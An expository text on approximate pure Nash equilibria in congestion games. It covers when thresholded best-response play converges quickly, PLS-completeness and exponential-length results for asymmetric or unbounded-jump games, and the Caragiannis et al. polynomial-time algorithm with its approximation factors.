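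A player who ignores small gains may still have to wait exponentially many steps before having a move worth making. Chien and Sinclair construct a game in which $n$ players move for any saving at all and must go through an exponentially long sequence of moves to reach equilibrium. Another player, who moves only if the saving exceeds a positive threshold, can stay on a private resource or switch to using all the resources of the others. The delays are set so that switching saves this player enough only once the others have reached their equilibrium.

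### A few resources with larger jumps

Chien and Sinclair also allow some resources to break the bounded-jump condition. With $k$ such resources, the limit is the original one raised to the power $2^k$. This is still polynomial when $k$ is fixed, but it grows very quickly with $k$. In the example with 100 players, one exceptional resource raises the limit from about 36,800 moves to about 1.4 billion.

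When there is one exceptional resource, the proof separates moves by players who keep using it from all other moves. If a player who isn't using the resource moves, or a player leaves it, the mover's strategy either before or after the move avoids the resource, so any player in the game can copy that strategy without joining the resource. Such moves lower the potential by a substantial share. Between them, only players who keep using the exceptional resource move. Its delay doesn't change, so these players are in a game with bounded jumps and must settle within the usual number of moves.

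Exceptional resources can divide players into classes with different strategies. For example, a resource whose delay becomes huge with more than 30 users can limit a certain set of strategies to 30 players. The result therefore covers games with a fixed number of classes. In an asymmetric game, every player may be in a class of their own, and the exponent would grow exponentially with the number of players. Awerbuch, Azar and colleagues, in *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games*, cite an example by Skopalik and Vöcking which shows that the theorem can't extend to asymmetric games in general.

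### A threshold in the slow cut game

Michel and Scott's cut game meets neither of Chien and Sinclair's conditions, because it is asymmetric and the resources that represent its edges have zero delay for one user and a positive delay for two. However, only one player can gain at each step, so we can work out the effect of a threshold by finding the first move that saves less than the threshold requires.

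As before, a player's cost is the total weight of their unsatisfied edges. Suppose players ignore moves that would cut their cost by less than 10 per cent. In the 12-player game, the first two moves each save more than this, but the third would save only 6.25 per cent, so play stops after the second.

The same happens with any number of levels. The first three costs to fall are multiples of powers of 8, so the percentages are the same in every game:

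| Player | Cost before | Cost after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_{n,1}$ | $8 \cdot 8^n$ | $7 \cdot 8^n$ | 12.5% |
| $v_{n,2}$ | $7 \cdot 8^n$ | $6 \cdot 8^n$ | 14.3% |
| $v_{n-1,1}$ | $16 \cdot 8^{n-1}$ | $15 \cdot 8^{n-1}$ | 6.25% |

At that point, only player $v_{n-1,1}$ can still gain by moving, and the move would reduce that player's cost by a factor of at most 16/15. The state is therefore a 1.07-approximate equilibrium. It can still be far from the exact equilibrium that play would otherwise reach. With 12 players, the total unsatisfied weight is 57 after two moves, compared with 9 at the end of the full sequence.

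Lower thresholds let play continue for longer. With 84 players, the numbers of moves are:

| Threshold | Moves before play stops |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 |
| 5% | 22 |
| 1% | 32 |
| 0.1% | 66 |
| 0.01% | 172 |
| None | 354,290 |

With the lower thresholds in the table, play always stops at the third player in some row. On level $m$, this player saves 1 unit out of $5 \cdot 8^m + 1$, which is 2.4 per cent on level 1, about 0.3 per cent on level 2 and about 0.04 per cent on level 3. With a threshold of 1 per cent, for example, play makes one full pass of level 1 and then stops at the third player on level 2. For any fixed threshold, once the game has enough levels, adding another level adds at most two moves.

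### Where costs start from

The size of a percentage gain depends on which costs we count. If we add the same amount to a player's cost in every state, the player's gains and the exact equilibria stay the same, but each gain becomes a smaller percentage of the player's cost. For instance, a driver who can save 5 minutes on a 40-minute motorway journey saves 12.5 per cent. If we also count the 20 minutes it takes to reach the motorway, the saving is only 8.3 per cent.

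Costs in a cut game with negative edges can be defined in two natural ways. The definition used so far counts uncut positive edges and cut negative edges. We could instead add up the weights of all uncut edges, keeping their signs, so that an uncut negative edge lowers a player's cost. For each player, the two costs always differ by the total absolute weight of the player's negative edges.

For $v_{0,1}$ in the 12-player game, the difference is 8. The third move now lowers the cost from 8 to 7 instead of from 16 to 15. This is a saving of 12.5 per cent, which exceeds the 10 per cent threshold. With 84 players and the same threshold, play stops after 22 moves instead of 2.

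This also affects how we should interpret the theorem for games whose exact equilibria are hard to find. When Chien and Sinclair adapted the clause game to have bounded jumps, they raised the clause delays and gave every player an extra resource with a large delay $D$. Take the example in which $x$ belongs to clauses of weight 5 and 3, and switches from true to false:

| Version of the game | Cost of $x$ before | Cost after | Saving |
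|---|---|---|---|
| Original delays | 5 | 3 | 40% |
| With $w$ added to each clause delay | 13 | 11 | 15.4% |
| With the extra resource as well ($D = 21$) | 34 | 32 | 5.9% |

The move saves 2 units in all three versions, but a 10 per cent threshold rules it out in the last one.

The effect is stronger with more clauses. Chien and Sinclair set $D$ to $2mw_{\max} + 1$, where $m$ is the number of clauses and $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight. By changing a variable's value, a player can save at most $w_{\max}$ on each clause that contains the variable. If no variable appears in more than a fifth of the clauses, the total saving is always less than 10 per cent of $D$. A player also can't gain by joining another player's extra resource, since that would cost at least $2D$. So every assignment of true and false to the variables is an approximate equilibrium at the 10 per cent threshold, even one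 that leaves a lot of weight unsatisfied.

In these adapted games, the highest value of the potential is at most three times the lowest. Chien and Sinclair show that we can replace $nC$ in the theorem with this ratio, which lowers the limit to about $2.2n/\varepsilon$ moves. From some starting states in the same games, every path to an exact equilibrium is exponentially long. Chien and Sinclair warn that the approximate equilibria may have little to do with those of the original game, and say they adapted the game only to show that the theorem can apply where exact equilibria are hard to find.

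Subtracting a constant can cause a different problem by making delays negative. A player's cost can then be zero or negative, and a percentage of it is no longer a sensible measure of a gain. *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium* (2011) lists non-negative delays as a condition of the theorem, alongside symmetry and bounded jumps.

### Approximate minima of the potential

We could also apply the threshold to the potential instead of to each player's cost. Suppose we allow a move only if it lowers the potential by more than a share $\varepsilon$. If the potential is always positive, the number of moves is at most

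$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{\Phi_{\max}}{\Phi_{\min}}.$$

This argument works without assuming symmetry or bounded jumps. Play stops at an approximate local minimum, a state from which no single move lowers the potential by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its current value.

In *Approximate Local Search in Combinatorial Optimization*, Orlin, Punnen and Schulz (2004) showed how to find an approximate local optimum in time polynomial in the problem size and $1/\varepsilon$, provided that one can search for a better neighbour in polynomial time. According to *On the Complexity of Local Search for Weighted Standard Set Problems* (2010), this result covers every linear combinatorial optimisation problem in PLS. In a linear problem, the value of a solution is the sum of the weights of its elements, such as the edges in a cut.

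This work partly inspired Chien and Sinclair's theorem, but they point out that an approximate local minimum of the potential need not be an approximate equilibrium. A player with a very low cost may be able to cut most of it while hardly changing the potential.

In the slow cut game with 84 players, the potential is about 7.4 billion when $v_{0,8}$ first has a reason to move. Moving would lower its cost from 8 to 2, but would lower the potential by less than a billionth. No other player can gain by moving at that point. The state is therefore an approximate local minimum for any $\varepsilon$ down to a billionth, even though one player could cut their cost by 75 per cent.

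Chien and Sinclair also note that selfish players would have no reason to follow such a method. Players would have to know the potential of the whole game and turn down moves that helped them but lowered the potential too little. With a threshold on their own costs, they only need to know their current cost and their cost after switching.

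## When is play still exponentially long although players ignore small gains?

Chien and Sinclair's theorem covers games in which all players have the same strategies. When players have different strategies, ignoring small gains may not help at all. Alexander Skopalik and Berthold Vöcking proved two results about this in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* (2008):

- Finding an $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete for every $\alpha > 1$ that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. With $\alpha = 100$, for example, it is enough to find a state in which nobody can cut their cost by more than 99 per cent, and even this is as hard as finding an exact equilibrium.
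- Some asymmetric games with bounded jumps have a starting state from which every sequence of $\alpha$-moves to an $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium is exponentially long.

The proof of PLS-completeness uses games in which every improving move divides the mover's cost by a large factor, so ignoring small gains doesn't rule out any moves.

### Weights without near ties

Skopalik and Vöcking's proof is long. *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems* (Scheder and Tantow, October 2025) gives a much shorter one by returning to games about true-or-false variables and weighted clauses. In this paper, a clause is a list of conditions, such as "$x$ or not $y$", and is satisfied if at least one of them holds.

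With arbitrary weights, a threshold can stop play at an assignment that a single change would improve. Scheder and Tantow give an example with four clauses: "not $y$" has weight 8, "$x$" and "not $x$" each have weight 2, and "$x$ or $y$" has weight 1. Let a player's cost be the total weight of the unsatisfied clauses that contain the player's variable. If both variables are false, the player who controls $x$ has a cost of 2 + 1 = 3. Switching $x$ to true would improve the assignment, but it would lower this cost only to 2, the weight of "not $x$". If players ignore moves that don't at least halve their cost, this player doesn't switch. Neither does the player who controls $y$, whose cost would rise from 1 to 8, so play stops.

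The gain is small because $x$ gives up a clause almost as heavy as the ones it satisfies. This can't happen if every clause outweighs all the lighter ones together, as with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The total satisfied weight is then a binary number with one digit per clause. The better of two assignments is the one that satisfies the heaviest clause on which they differ. We can therefore replace the powers of 2 with powers of any larger number without changing which moves are improvements.

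### The short proof

Take a list of $m$ clauses, numbered from 0 (the lightest) to $m-1$ (the heaviest), with at most four variables in each. Scheder and Tantow turn it into a congestion game:

1. Each variable is a player with two strategies, "true" and "false".
2. Each clause is a resource. A player uses it when the player's current value doesn't help to satisfy the clause. For "$x$ or not $y$", player $x$ uses the resource while false, and player $y$ uses it while true.
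3. Clause $j$ has delay $(1+\alpha)^j$ if all of its players use it, and 0 otherwise.

The players of a clause all use it exactly when it is unsatisfied. A player's cost is therefore the total weight of the unsatisfied clauses that contain the player's variable, and Rosenthal's potential is the total weight of all unsatisfied clauses.

Suppose player $x$ has an improving move, and let $j$ be the heaviest clause that the move switches between satisfied and unsatisfied.

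- The move must satisfy clause $j$, because the lighter clauses together could not make up for losing it. Before the move, $x$ therefore has a cost of at least $(1+\alpha)^j$.
- After the move, $x$ has no cost from any clause heavier than $j$. If such a clause contained $x$ and were unsatisfied, the old value of $x$ would have satisfied it, so the move would have changed a clause heavier than $j$.
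- The remaining cost can come only from clauses lighter than $j$, so it is at most

$$\sum_{l=0}^{j-1}(1+\alpha)^l = \frac{(1+\alpha)^j - 1}{\alpha}.$$

Every improving move lowers the player's cost to less than $1/\alpha$ of its previous value, so every improving move is an $\alpha$-move. The $\alpha$-approximate equilibria are therefore the same as the exact equilibria, which are the assignments that no single change improves.

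For $\alpha = 2$, the weights are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. If the heaviest clause that changes has weight 27, the moving player's cost falls from at least 27 to at most 1 + 3 + 9 = 13. With powers of 2 as weights, the corresponding move might lower the cost only from 8 to 7.

| Weight of heaviest clause that changes | Highest possible cost after the move | Cost divided by at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
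| 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 27 | 13 | 2.08 |
| 81 | 40 | 2.025 |
| 59,049 | 29,524 | 2.00003 |

A higher threshold only requires larger weights. For $\alpha = 10$, the weights are 1, 11, 121, 1,331 and so on, and a cost of at least 1,331 falls to at most 133. The game's description is still short because the number of digits in the largest delay grows only in proportion to the number of clauses. With 100 clauses and $\alpha = 2$, that delay has 48 digits.

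### Why the clause problem is hard

The proof also requires the clause problem to be PLS-complete with these special weights, and showing this takes up most of Scheder and Tantow's paper. They start from a logic circuit that outputs a binary number. The task is to find an input where changing any single bit would not increase that number.

Scheder and Tantow extend the circuit so that it also computes the best input one change away. They describe two copies of it with clauses, and one variable determines which copy is active. The inactive copy switches to the improved input one bit at a time and corrects its gates. If its output is then higher than the active copy's, the copies exchange roles. An earlier construction by Mark Krentel required some pairs of clauses to have equal weights. Scheder and Tantow avoid this by adding variables that store the best output so far, and others that let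 this record change just before the copies exchange roles.

This works only if the clauses have enough variables. If each clause has at most two variables, we can find the best assignment by going through the clauses from heaviest to lightest and keeping each one compatible with those already kept. Scheder and Tantow leave the case of three variables open.

In a cut game with such weights, even ordinary play is fast. Each player's heaviest edge outweighs all the player's other edges together, so the player gains by switching exactly when that edge is unsatisfied. After switching, the player gains nothing by moving again until the neighbour on that edge moves. Following heaviest edges from player to player always leads to two players who share a heaviest edge, and those two make at most one move between them. So $n$ players make at most $n(n-1)/2$ moves. Clauses with more variables allow longer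 play because a clause affects a player's choice only while none of its other variables satisfies it. The heaviest clause that affects a player's choice can therefore change during play.

The reductions from circuits to clauses and from clauses to games are both tight, so some games have starting states from which every sequence of $\alpha$-moves is exponentially long. Finding an $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium that $\alpha$-moves can reach from a given state is also PSPACE-complete, as Skopalik and Vöcking had already shown.

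### Smoother delays

Scheder and Tantow show that play can also be exponentially long with exponential delays or polynomial delays with positive coefficients, which may seem less artificial than a delay that stays at zero until the last player arrives. They first add players with only one strategy, so that every clause has exactly four players. Clause $j$ with $k$ users then has delay $f(mk + j)$, where $f$ grows by a factor of at least $1+\alpha$ whenever its argument increases by 1.

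Under this rule, a resource with more users always has a longer delay. If two resources have the same number of users, the one with the heavier clause has the longer delay. No two delays are close together, so by essentially the same sum as before, any change that improves the assignment is an $\alpha$-move.

The function $f(x)$ can be, for example, $(1+\alpha)^x$ or $x^d$ with $d \ge 5m\ln(1+\alpha)$. With $m = 100$ clauses and $\alpha = 2$, the degree $d$ has to be at least about 550.

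The new delays also allow moves that have no equivalent in the clause problem. For instance, a player might reduce the number of users on an important resource from three to two without changing whether any clause is satisfied. Such moves could create shortcuts. To keep the reduction tight, Scheder and Tantow design the clauses so that changing any variable changes whether at least one clause is satisfied.

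In all these games, each player has at most two strategies and at most four players can use each resource. So an approximate equilibrium can be hard to find even when players have few strategies and few players can use each resource. But the jumps in delay are enormous. With exponential delays, 100 clauses and $\alpha = 2$, one more user multiplies a resource's delay by $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$.

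Skopalik and Vöcking (2007) address bounded jumps in *Inapproximability of Congestion Games*. They state that, for suitable constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ greater than 1 and every $n$, there is a game with $n$ players and jumps of at most a factor $\gamma$ in which some state is exponentially many moves away from every $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium. The number of resources grows only in proportion to $n$. This result concerns the length of play, so it doesn't rule out finding an approximate equilibrium of such games quickly by another method.

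### A game that runs a circuit

Skopalik and Vöcking also sketch their original proof of PLS-completeness, in which the players simulate a logic circuit directly. The circuit consists of NAND gates, whose output is 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Each gate has an output player, who shares resources with two input players:

- If the output player chooses 1, it shares a resource with every input player who also chooses 1. This resource has a delay only when all three use it.
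- If the output player chooses 0, it shares a separate resource with each input player who also chooses 0. Each of these has a delay when two players use it.

The output player can therefore avoid any delay only by choosing the correct output. The delay at gate $i$ is $\alpha^{2i}$, and gates closer to the circuit's input have higher numbers, so players near the input face much larger delays than those near the output. This makes changes spread forwards through the circuit.

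This makes it difficult to feed an improved input back to the start, because the players at the end of the circuit can impose only delays too small to make the input players move. Skopalik and Vöcking solve this with a group of "clock" players, whose delays are large enough. These players trigger changes to the input as they count down. Another player, the controller, works with extra circuits to keep the clock's number at least as high as the value the search is meant to lower, so the clock can stop only when no single change to the input would lower that value.

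### Why players can't copy the mover

Chien and Sinclair's proof relies on every player being able to copy the mover's new strategy. In the clause game, players can't do this, because each can use only the clauses that contain their own variable. Suppose $\alpha = 2$, and player $h$ has an unsatisfied clause of weight $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion. Switching would leave a clause of weight $3^{21}$ unsatisfied, so $h$ doesn't switch. Another player can switch and lower their cost from 3 to 1. This move cuts the player's cost by two thirds but the potential by less than a billionth.

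In a symmetric game with bounded jumps, $h$ could copy that move and have a cost of at most $\gamma$. With 100 players, $\gamma = 2$ and a threshold of one half, Chien and Sinclair's argument guarantees that each move lowers the potential by at least 1/400 of its value. The clause game has no such guarantee.

Players with small costs can't keep making large percentage gains forever by themselves, since each move lowers the potential. But players with larger costs can give them new reasons to move. A player who satisfies a clause of weight 27 may leave clauses of weight 9, 3 and 1 unsatisfied. The potential falls by at least 14, but other players may now have new costs of up to 13. Their moves can in turn affect lighter clauses. Michel and Scott's game restarts small moves in a similar way, but in this game a threshold doesn't stop play early.

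Giving all players the same strategies doesn't guarantee fast play if jumps are unbounded. In *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays*, Magniez, de Rougemont and colleagues (2011) adapt a trick that Fabrikant and colleagues used for exact equilibria, which attaches an extra resource to each original player's strategies. Sharing one of these resources costs $D/(1-\varepsilon)$, where $D$ is at least any player's total cost in the original game, so anyone sharing such a resource can save more than the threshold by moving to an original player's strategies that nobody is using. An approximate equilibrium is therefore as hard to find as in the asymmetric game.

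Chien and Sinclair accordingly describe bounded jumps as a stronger kind of symmetry, because they prevent one player from locking another out of a resource. For games with positive delays, the results are:

| Strategies | Bounded jumps | Unbounded jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | Play is fast if everyone regularly gets a turn | Finding an approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete |
| Different | Play can be exponentially long | Finding an approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete |

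### Negative offsets and high degrees

Linear delays can also make approximate equilibria hard to find if they include a negative constant. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues, 2018) reworks Skopalik and Vöcking's circuit so that at most two players can use any resource. Only the delays for one and two users then matter, and a linear function can match any two values. For example, a resource with delay 0 for one user and $w$ for two has the linear delay $wx - w$, where $x$ is the number of users. The constant $-w$ is negative, but no user ever has a negative delay. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that finding an $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium with such delays is PLS-complete for every $\alpha > 1$ that can be computed in polynomial time.

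Removing the constant from the delays can greatly reduce the factor by which a move lowers a player's cost. Suppose a player in a cut game has an uncut edge of weight 27 and a cut edge of weight 9. With delays of $wx - w$, switching sides lowers the player's cost from 27 to 9, a factor of 3. With delays of $wx$, the same move lowers it from 54 + 9 = 63 to 27 + 18 = 45, a factor of only 1.4. Every state of a cut game with delays of $wx$ is a 2-approximate equilibrium, because each edge always costs a player either $w$ or $2w$.

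The fixed delays in Ackermann and colleagues' road networks cause a similar problem. In the triangle example, they reduce $b$'s saving from half of its cost to less than 9 per cent. The grid therefore doesn't prove that approximate equilibria are hard to find in road networks, although Skopalik and Vöcking conjectured in 2007 that finding them is PLS-hard there too.

Polynomial delays with no negative coefficients can jump sharply only if their degree is high. Adding a second user multiplies a delay of degree $d$ by at most $2^d$, so a jump from 1 to $3^{99}$ requires a degree of at least 157. In the hard games of Caragiannis and colleagues, the degree therefore grows with the number of players. In Scheder and Tantow's games, it grows in proportion to the number of clauses and to $\ln(1+\alpha)$.

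### Negative delays

Delays can be negative, for example when an authority pays drivers to use certain roads. A player's cost may then be negative too, so Magniez and colleagues count a saving as large if it exceeds a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the cost's absolute value.

If some delays are positive and others negative, approximate equilibria can be hard to find even in symmetric games with bounded jumps. Magniez and colleagues show this by splitting each large jump between two resources that players always use together. Suppose a resource has delay 0 for up to three users and 27 for four. We can replace it with this pair:

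| Number of users | Positive resource | Negative resource | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 18 | −18 | 0 |
| 4 | 36 | −9 | 27 |

The delay on each resource changes by a factor of only 2, but the total delay jumps from 0 to 27. Replacing every jump in a hard symmetric game this way leaves each player's cost in every state unchanged, so the approximate equilibria are also unchanged. A similar construction works when each delay can change sign but not absolute value.

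When all delays are negative, however, play in symmetric games with bounded jumps is fast again. Magniez and colleagues prove that it takes at most on the order of

$$\frac{\gamma n^2 + nm}{\varepsilon}\,\log(nmD)$$

moves if the player with the largest absolute saving always goes first. Here $m$ is the number of resources and $D$ is the largest absolute delay. Unused resources matter in this proof because joining one can lower a player's cost considerably.

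None of these hardness results covers linear delays, or polynomial delays of a fixed degree, when all coefficients are non-negative. Such delays have bounded jumps, and Caragiannis and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm that computes approximate equilibria for them even when players have different strategies available. For linear delays, it guarantees a factor slightly above 2. Caragiannis and colleagues believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee factors arbitrarily close to 1, but Scheder and Tantow note that nobody has proved a lower bound for delays of fixed degree.

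## How is an approximate equilibrium reached when players have different options?

When players have different strategies, they can't always copy the player who just moved, and moves by players with high costs can keep giving players with low costs new reasons to move. If delays can be any function of the number of users, finding an approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete, as *PLS-complete problems with lexicographic cost functions* also proves. But many delays are low-degree polynomials with non-negative coefficients, and in 2011 Caragiannis and colleagues found an order of moves that leads to an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time for such games. Players with high costs settle before players with lower costs.

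### The order of moves

Suppose there are $n$ players and the delays have degree at most $d$, so $d = 1$ for linear delays. A constant $\psi > 0$ sets the precision. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute each player's *lone cost*, the lowest cost the player could have if nobody else were playing.
2. Sort the players into blocks by lone cost. Block 1 starts at the highest lone cost, and the upper limit of each block is $2^{d+1}n^{2\psi+d+1}$ times lower than that of the block before.
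3. Put every player on the strategy that would be best if they were alone.
4. In phase 1, let the players in blocks 1 and 2 make best responses, one at a time. A player in block 1 may move only if this divides their cost by more than a factor $p$. A player in block 2 needs only a factor $q = 1 + n^{-\psi}$, which is just above 1. When nobody has such a move left, freeze block 1 for good.
5. In phase 2, do the same with blocks 2 and 3. Players in block 2 now need a gain of a factor $p$, and players in block 3 need a factor $q$. Then freeze block 2, and continue in this way to the last block.

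With linear delays, 10 players and $\psi = 1$, each block's upper limit is $4 \cdot 10^4 = 40{,}000$ times the next block's. If the highest lone cost is 8,000,000, block 1 contains the players with lone costs above 200, and block 2 contains those with lone costs above 0.005 and up to 200. Here $q$ is 1.1 and $p$ is about 3.2.

A player's lone cost limits their later costs. With $n$ users, a resource's delay is at most $n^d$ times its delay with one user. A player can always return to their lone choice, so their cost right after a best response is at most $n^d$ times their lone cost. In the example, a player with a lone cost of 0.004 has a cost of at most 0.04 after a best response. This player therefore only uses resources with delays of at most 0.04, and can't noticeably affect anyone in block 1.

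Players in neighbouring blocks can still affect each other, since their lone costs may be nearly equal, such as 201 and 199. If block 1 froze before block 2 had moved, players in block 2 might later crowd onto the resources of frozen players and multiply their costs. The algorithm avoids this by letting players in block 2 move during phase 1, even for small gains, so that they have almost settled by the time block 1 freezes.

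### Why each phase is short

Let $b_i$ be the upper limit of block $i$. Everyone who moves in phase 1 has a lone cost above $b_3$, so they still pay more than $b_3$ after moving. Since each move divides the mover's cost by more than $q$, it saves more than $(q-1)\,b_3$. At the start of the phase, each player in the two blocks pays at most $n^d b_1$, so the potential of the game among them is at most $n^{d+1}b_1$. Dividing this potential by the smallest saving gives a limit on the number of moves in phase 1. Since $b_1$ is $(2^{d+1}n^{2\psi+d+1})^2$ times $b_3$, and $q-1$ is $n^{-\psi}$, the limit works out at

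$$4^{d+1}\,n^{5\psi+3d+3}.$$

The same argument gives a lower limit for each later phase. The algorithm skips empty blocks, so there are at most $n$ phases regardless of the size of the delays, even if players' costs when alone range from a billionth to a trillion.

The limit is polynomial but very high. With linear delays, 1,000 players and $\psi = 1$, it allows about $1.6 \times 10^{34}$ moves in phase 1. That is still far fewer than the number of states, which is more than $10^{300}$ if each player has two strategies.

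### Why frozen players stay nearly settled

At the start of phase 2, no player in block 2 has a move that gains more than a factor $q$, because phase 1 continued until no such moves remained. But a move by a player in block 3 can give a player in block 2 a gain of more than $p$, and that player's move can do the same for others. Caragiannis and colleagues show that such a chain can't involve much cost, and the same argument works for every later phase $i$.

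With everyone else's choices fixed, the players who move in phase $i$ play a game among themselves. Let $\Phi_{\text{start}}$ and $\Phi_{\text{end}}$ be the potential of this game at the start and end of the phase. Suppose $\Phi_{\text{start}}$ is so large that we can ignore the costs of the movers from block $i+1$.

- Let $c_u$ be what player $u$ pays just after their last move of the phase. If the movers arrived in the order of their last moves and each paid the delays on arrival, these payments would add up to $\Phi_{\text{end}}$. When $u$ made their last move, everyone earlier in this order was already in their final place, so $u$ really paid at least that much. Therefore $\Phi_{\text{end}} \le \sum_u c_u$.
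- Each of these last moves divided the mover's cost by more than $p$, so it lowered the potential by more than $(p-1)\,c_u$. Therefore $(p-1)\sum_u c_u \le \Phi_{\text{start}} - \Phi_{\text{end}}$.

Together, these inequalities give $\Phi_{\text{end}} \le \Phi_{\text{start}}/p$. But the movers from block $i$ started the phase in a $q$-approximate equilibrium, where the potential is at most $\theta$ times its minimum, so no sequence of moves can bring it below $\Phi_{\text{start}}/\theta$. The algorithm sets $p$ slightly higher than $\theta$, so these two bounds contradict each other, and $\Phi_{\text{start}}$ can't be that large. With the costs of block $i+1$ included, the proof shows that $\Phi_{\text{start}}$ is at most $b_i/(2^d n^\psi)$, or one twentieth of $b_i$ in the example with 10 players.

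A player in block $t$ freezes at the end of phase $t$. In a later phase $k$, this player's cost can rise only on resources that the movers of that phase use. The delays on those resources add up to at most the movers' potential, since each delay is one of the terms in that potential. So the frozen player's cost rises by at most $b_k/n^\psi$. By a similar argument, the cost of switching to any other strategy falls by at most the same amount.

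The limits $b_k$ shrink so quickly that these changes add up to at most $2b_{t+1}/n^\psi$ over all later phases. The player's lone cost is above $b_{t+1}$, and no strategy ever costs less than the lone cost, so the changes are at most a fraction $2/n^\psi$ of the cost of any alternative. Since the player had no move that gained more than a factor of $p$ when they froze, they can't gain more than a factor of $p(1 + 4/n^\psi)$ at the end of the algorithm.

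### Where the factor of 2 comes from

The guarantee depends mainly on $\theta$, the largest possible ratio between the potential at a $q$-approximate equilibrium and its minimum. For linear delays, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that

$$\theta = \frac{2q}{2-q}.$$

We can see why when each resource $r$ has delay $a_r x$, where $x$ is its number of users. Let $k_r$ be the number of users of $r$ in the approximate equilibrium $S$, and $k_r^*$ the number in the state $S^*$ with the lowest potential. The potential of $S$ is then $\sum_r a_r k_r(k_r+1)/2$.

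1. In $S$, each player pays at most $q$ times what they would pay after switching to their strategy in $S^*$. If they switched, each resource would have at most one extra user. Adding this up over all players gives $\sum_r a_r k_r^2 \le q \sum_r a_r k_r^*(k_r+1)$.
2. For whole numbers, $k\,k^* \le \tfrac12 k^2 - \tfrac12 k + (k^*)^2$.
3. Add $\sum_r a_r k_r$ to the left side of the first inequality, and $q$ times this sum to the right. The left side becomes $2\Phi(S)$. By the second inequality, the right side is at most $q\,\Phi(S) + 2q\,\Phi(S^*)$.

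Rearranging gives $\Phi(S) \le \frac{2q}{2-q}\,\Phi(S^*)$. As $q$ approaches 1, the factor $\frac{2q}{2-q}$ approaches 2, as does the whole algorithm's guarantee of $2 + O(n^{-\psi})$. With $\psi = 1$ and 1,000 players, the guarantee is about 2.02, so at the end no player can save much more than half of their cost by moving. With 10 players, it is more than 4. A larger $\psi$ improves the guarantee but widens the blocks and raises the limit on the number of moves.

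The ratio of 2 can occur even at an exact equilibrium. Suppose there are six resources, and the delay of each equals its number of users. Three players each have a short option and a long one:

| Player | Short option | Long option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $g_1, h_1$ | $g_2, h_2, h_3$ |
| 2 | $g_2, h_2$ | $g_3, h_1, h_3$ |
| 3 | $g_3, h_3$ | $g_1, h_1, h_2$ |

If all three take the short option, each resource has one user and the potential is 6. If all three take the long option, each $g$ has one user and each $h$ has two, so the potential is 12 and every player's cost is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A player who switched to the short option would be the second user of one resource and the third user of another, with a cost of 2 + 3 = 5, so nobody gains by switching.

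For polynomial delays of degree $d$, the guarantee is $d^{O(d)}$, so it grows no faster than $d$ raised to a constant multiple of $d$. The algorithm stays the same, but the potential at an approximate equilibrium can be much further above its minimum.

### Who sets the order

Every move in the algorithm is a best response that benefits the player who makes it. Players don't have to know the potential or anyone else's costs. The limit on the number of moves doesn't depend on how many strategies players have.

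But players wouldn't follow this order on their own. Someone has to put them on their lone choices and sort them into blocks. Players in the lower blocks must then wait, even if they could immediately cut their costs by 90 per cent. Players in the current block must turn down gains below $p$ while their neighbours in the next block take gains just above $q$. Chien and Sinclair's theorem for symmetric games requires far less coordination, since almost any order works as long as everyone regularly gets a turn.

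### Showing players different delays

The example with six resources shows that $\theta$ can't be less than 2 if players respond to their real costs. *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi, 2020) avoids this limit by having players who need a gain of only $q$ respond to modified delays, while players who need a gain of $p$ still respond to the real ones. The aim is to choose modified delays whose equilibria have a lower real potential.

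Let $f(k)$ be the real delay of a resource with $k$ users, $f'(k)$ the modified delay, and $\phi(k) = f(1) + \dots + f(k)$ the resource's part of the real potential. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi look for modified delays that satisfy

$$k^* f'(k+1) - k f'(k) + \phi(k) \le \lambda\,\phi(k^*)$$

for all whole numbers $k$ and $k^*$, with $\lambda$ as small as possible. At an equilibrium for the modified delays, the players' current costs add up to at most what they would pay by switching individually to their strategies in $S^*$. So when we add up the inequality over all resources, the first two terms together are at least zero. What remains is $\Phi(S) \le \lambda\,\Phi(S^*)$, and $\lambda$ takes the place of 2 in the guarantee.

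The same condition must hold when some of a resource's users are frozen, which implies that $f'(k)$ is at least $f(k)$. All these conditions are linear in $\lambda$ and the modified delays, so linear programming can find the best values.

For the delay $f(k) = k$, a few of the conditions already show roughly what the answer must be:

- With $k = 0$ and $k^* = 1$, the condition says that $f'(1) \le \lambda$.
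- With $k = 1$ and $k^* = 1$, it says that $f'(2) \le f'(1) + \lambda - 1$, which is at most $2\lambda - 1$.
- With $k = 2$ and $k^* = 1$, it says that $f'(3) \le 2f'(2) + \lambda - 3$, which is at most $5\lambda - 5$.

Since $f'(3)$ must be at least 3, $\lambda$ can't be lower than 1.6. The best value that meets all the conditions is about 1.61. The modified delays for one, two and three users are then about 1.6, 2.2 and 3.0, so the delay for one user increases the most.

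These delays make the players leave the bad equilibrium in the example. A player on the long option now has a total delay of 1.6 + 2.2 + 2.2 = 6.0. Switching to the short option would reduce it to 2.2 + 3.0 = 5.2, so the player moves.

The improvement is larger for higher degrees:

| Degree of delays | Earlier factor | Factor with modified delays | Largest saving a player may still have |
|---|---|---|---|
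| 1 | 2 | 1.61 | 38% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.35 | 70% |
| 3 | 20 | 8.60 | 88% |
| 4 | 111 | 27.46 | 96% |
| 5 | 571 | 98.14 | 99% |

An arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$ must be added to each factor. The guarantee is already weak for cubic delays, where a player may still be able to reduce their cost by almost nine tenths (last column).

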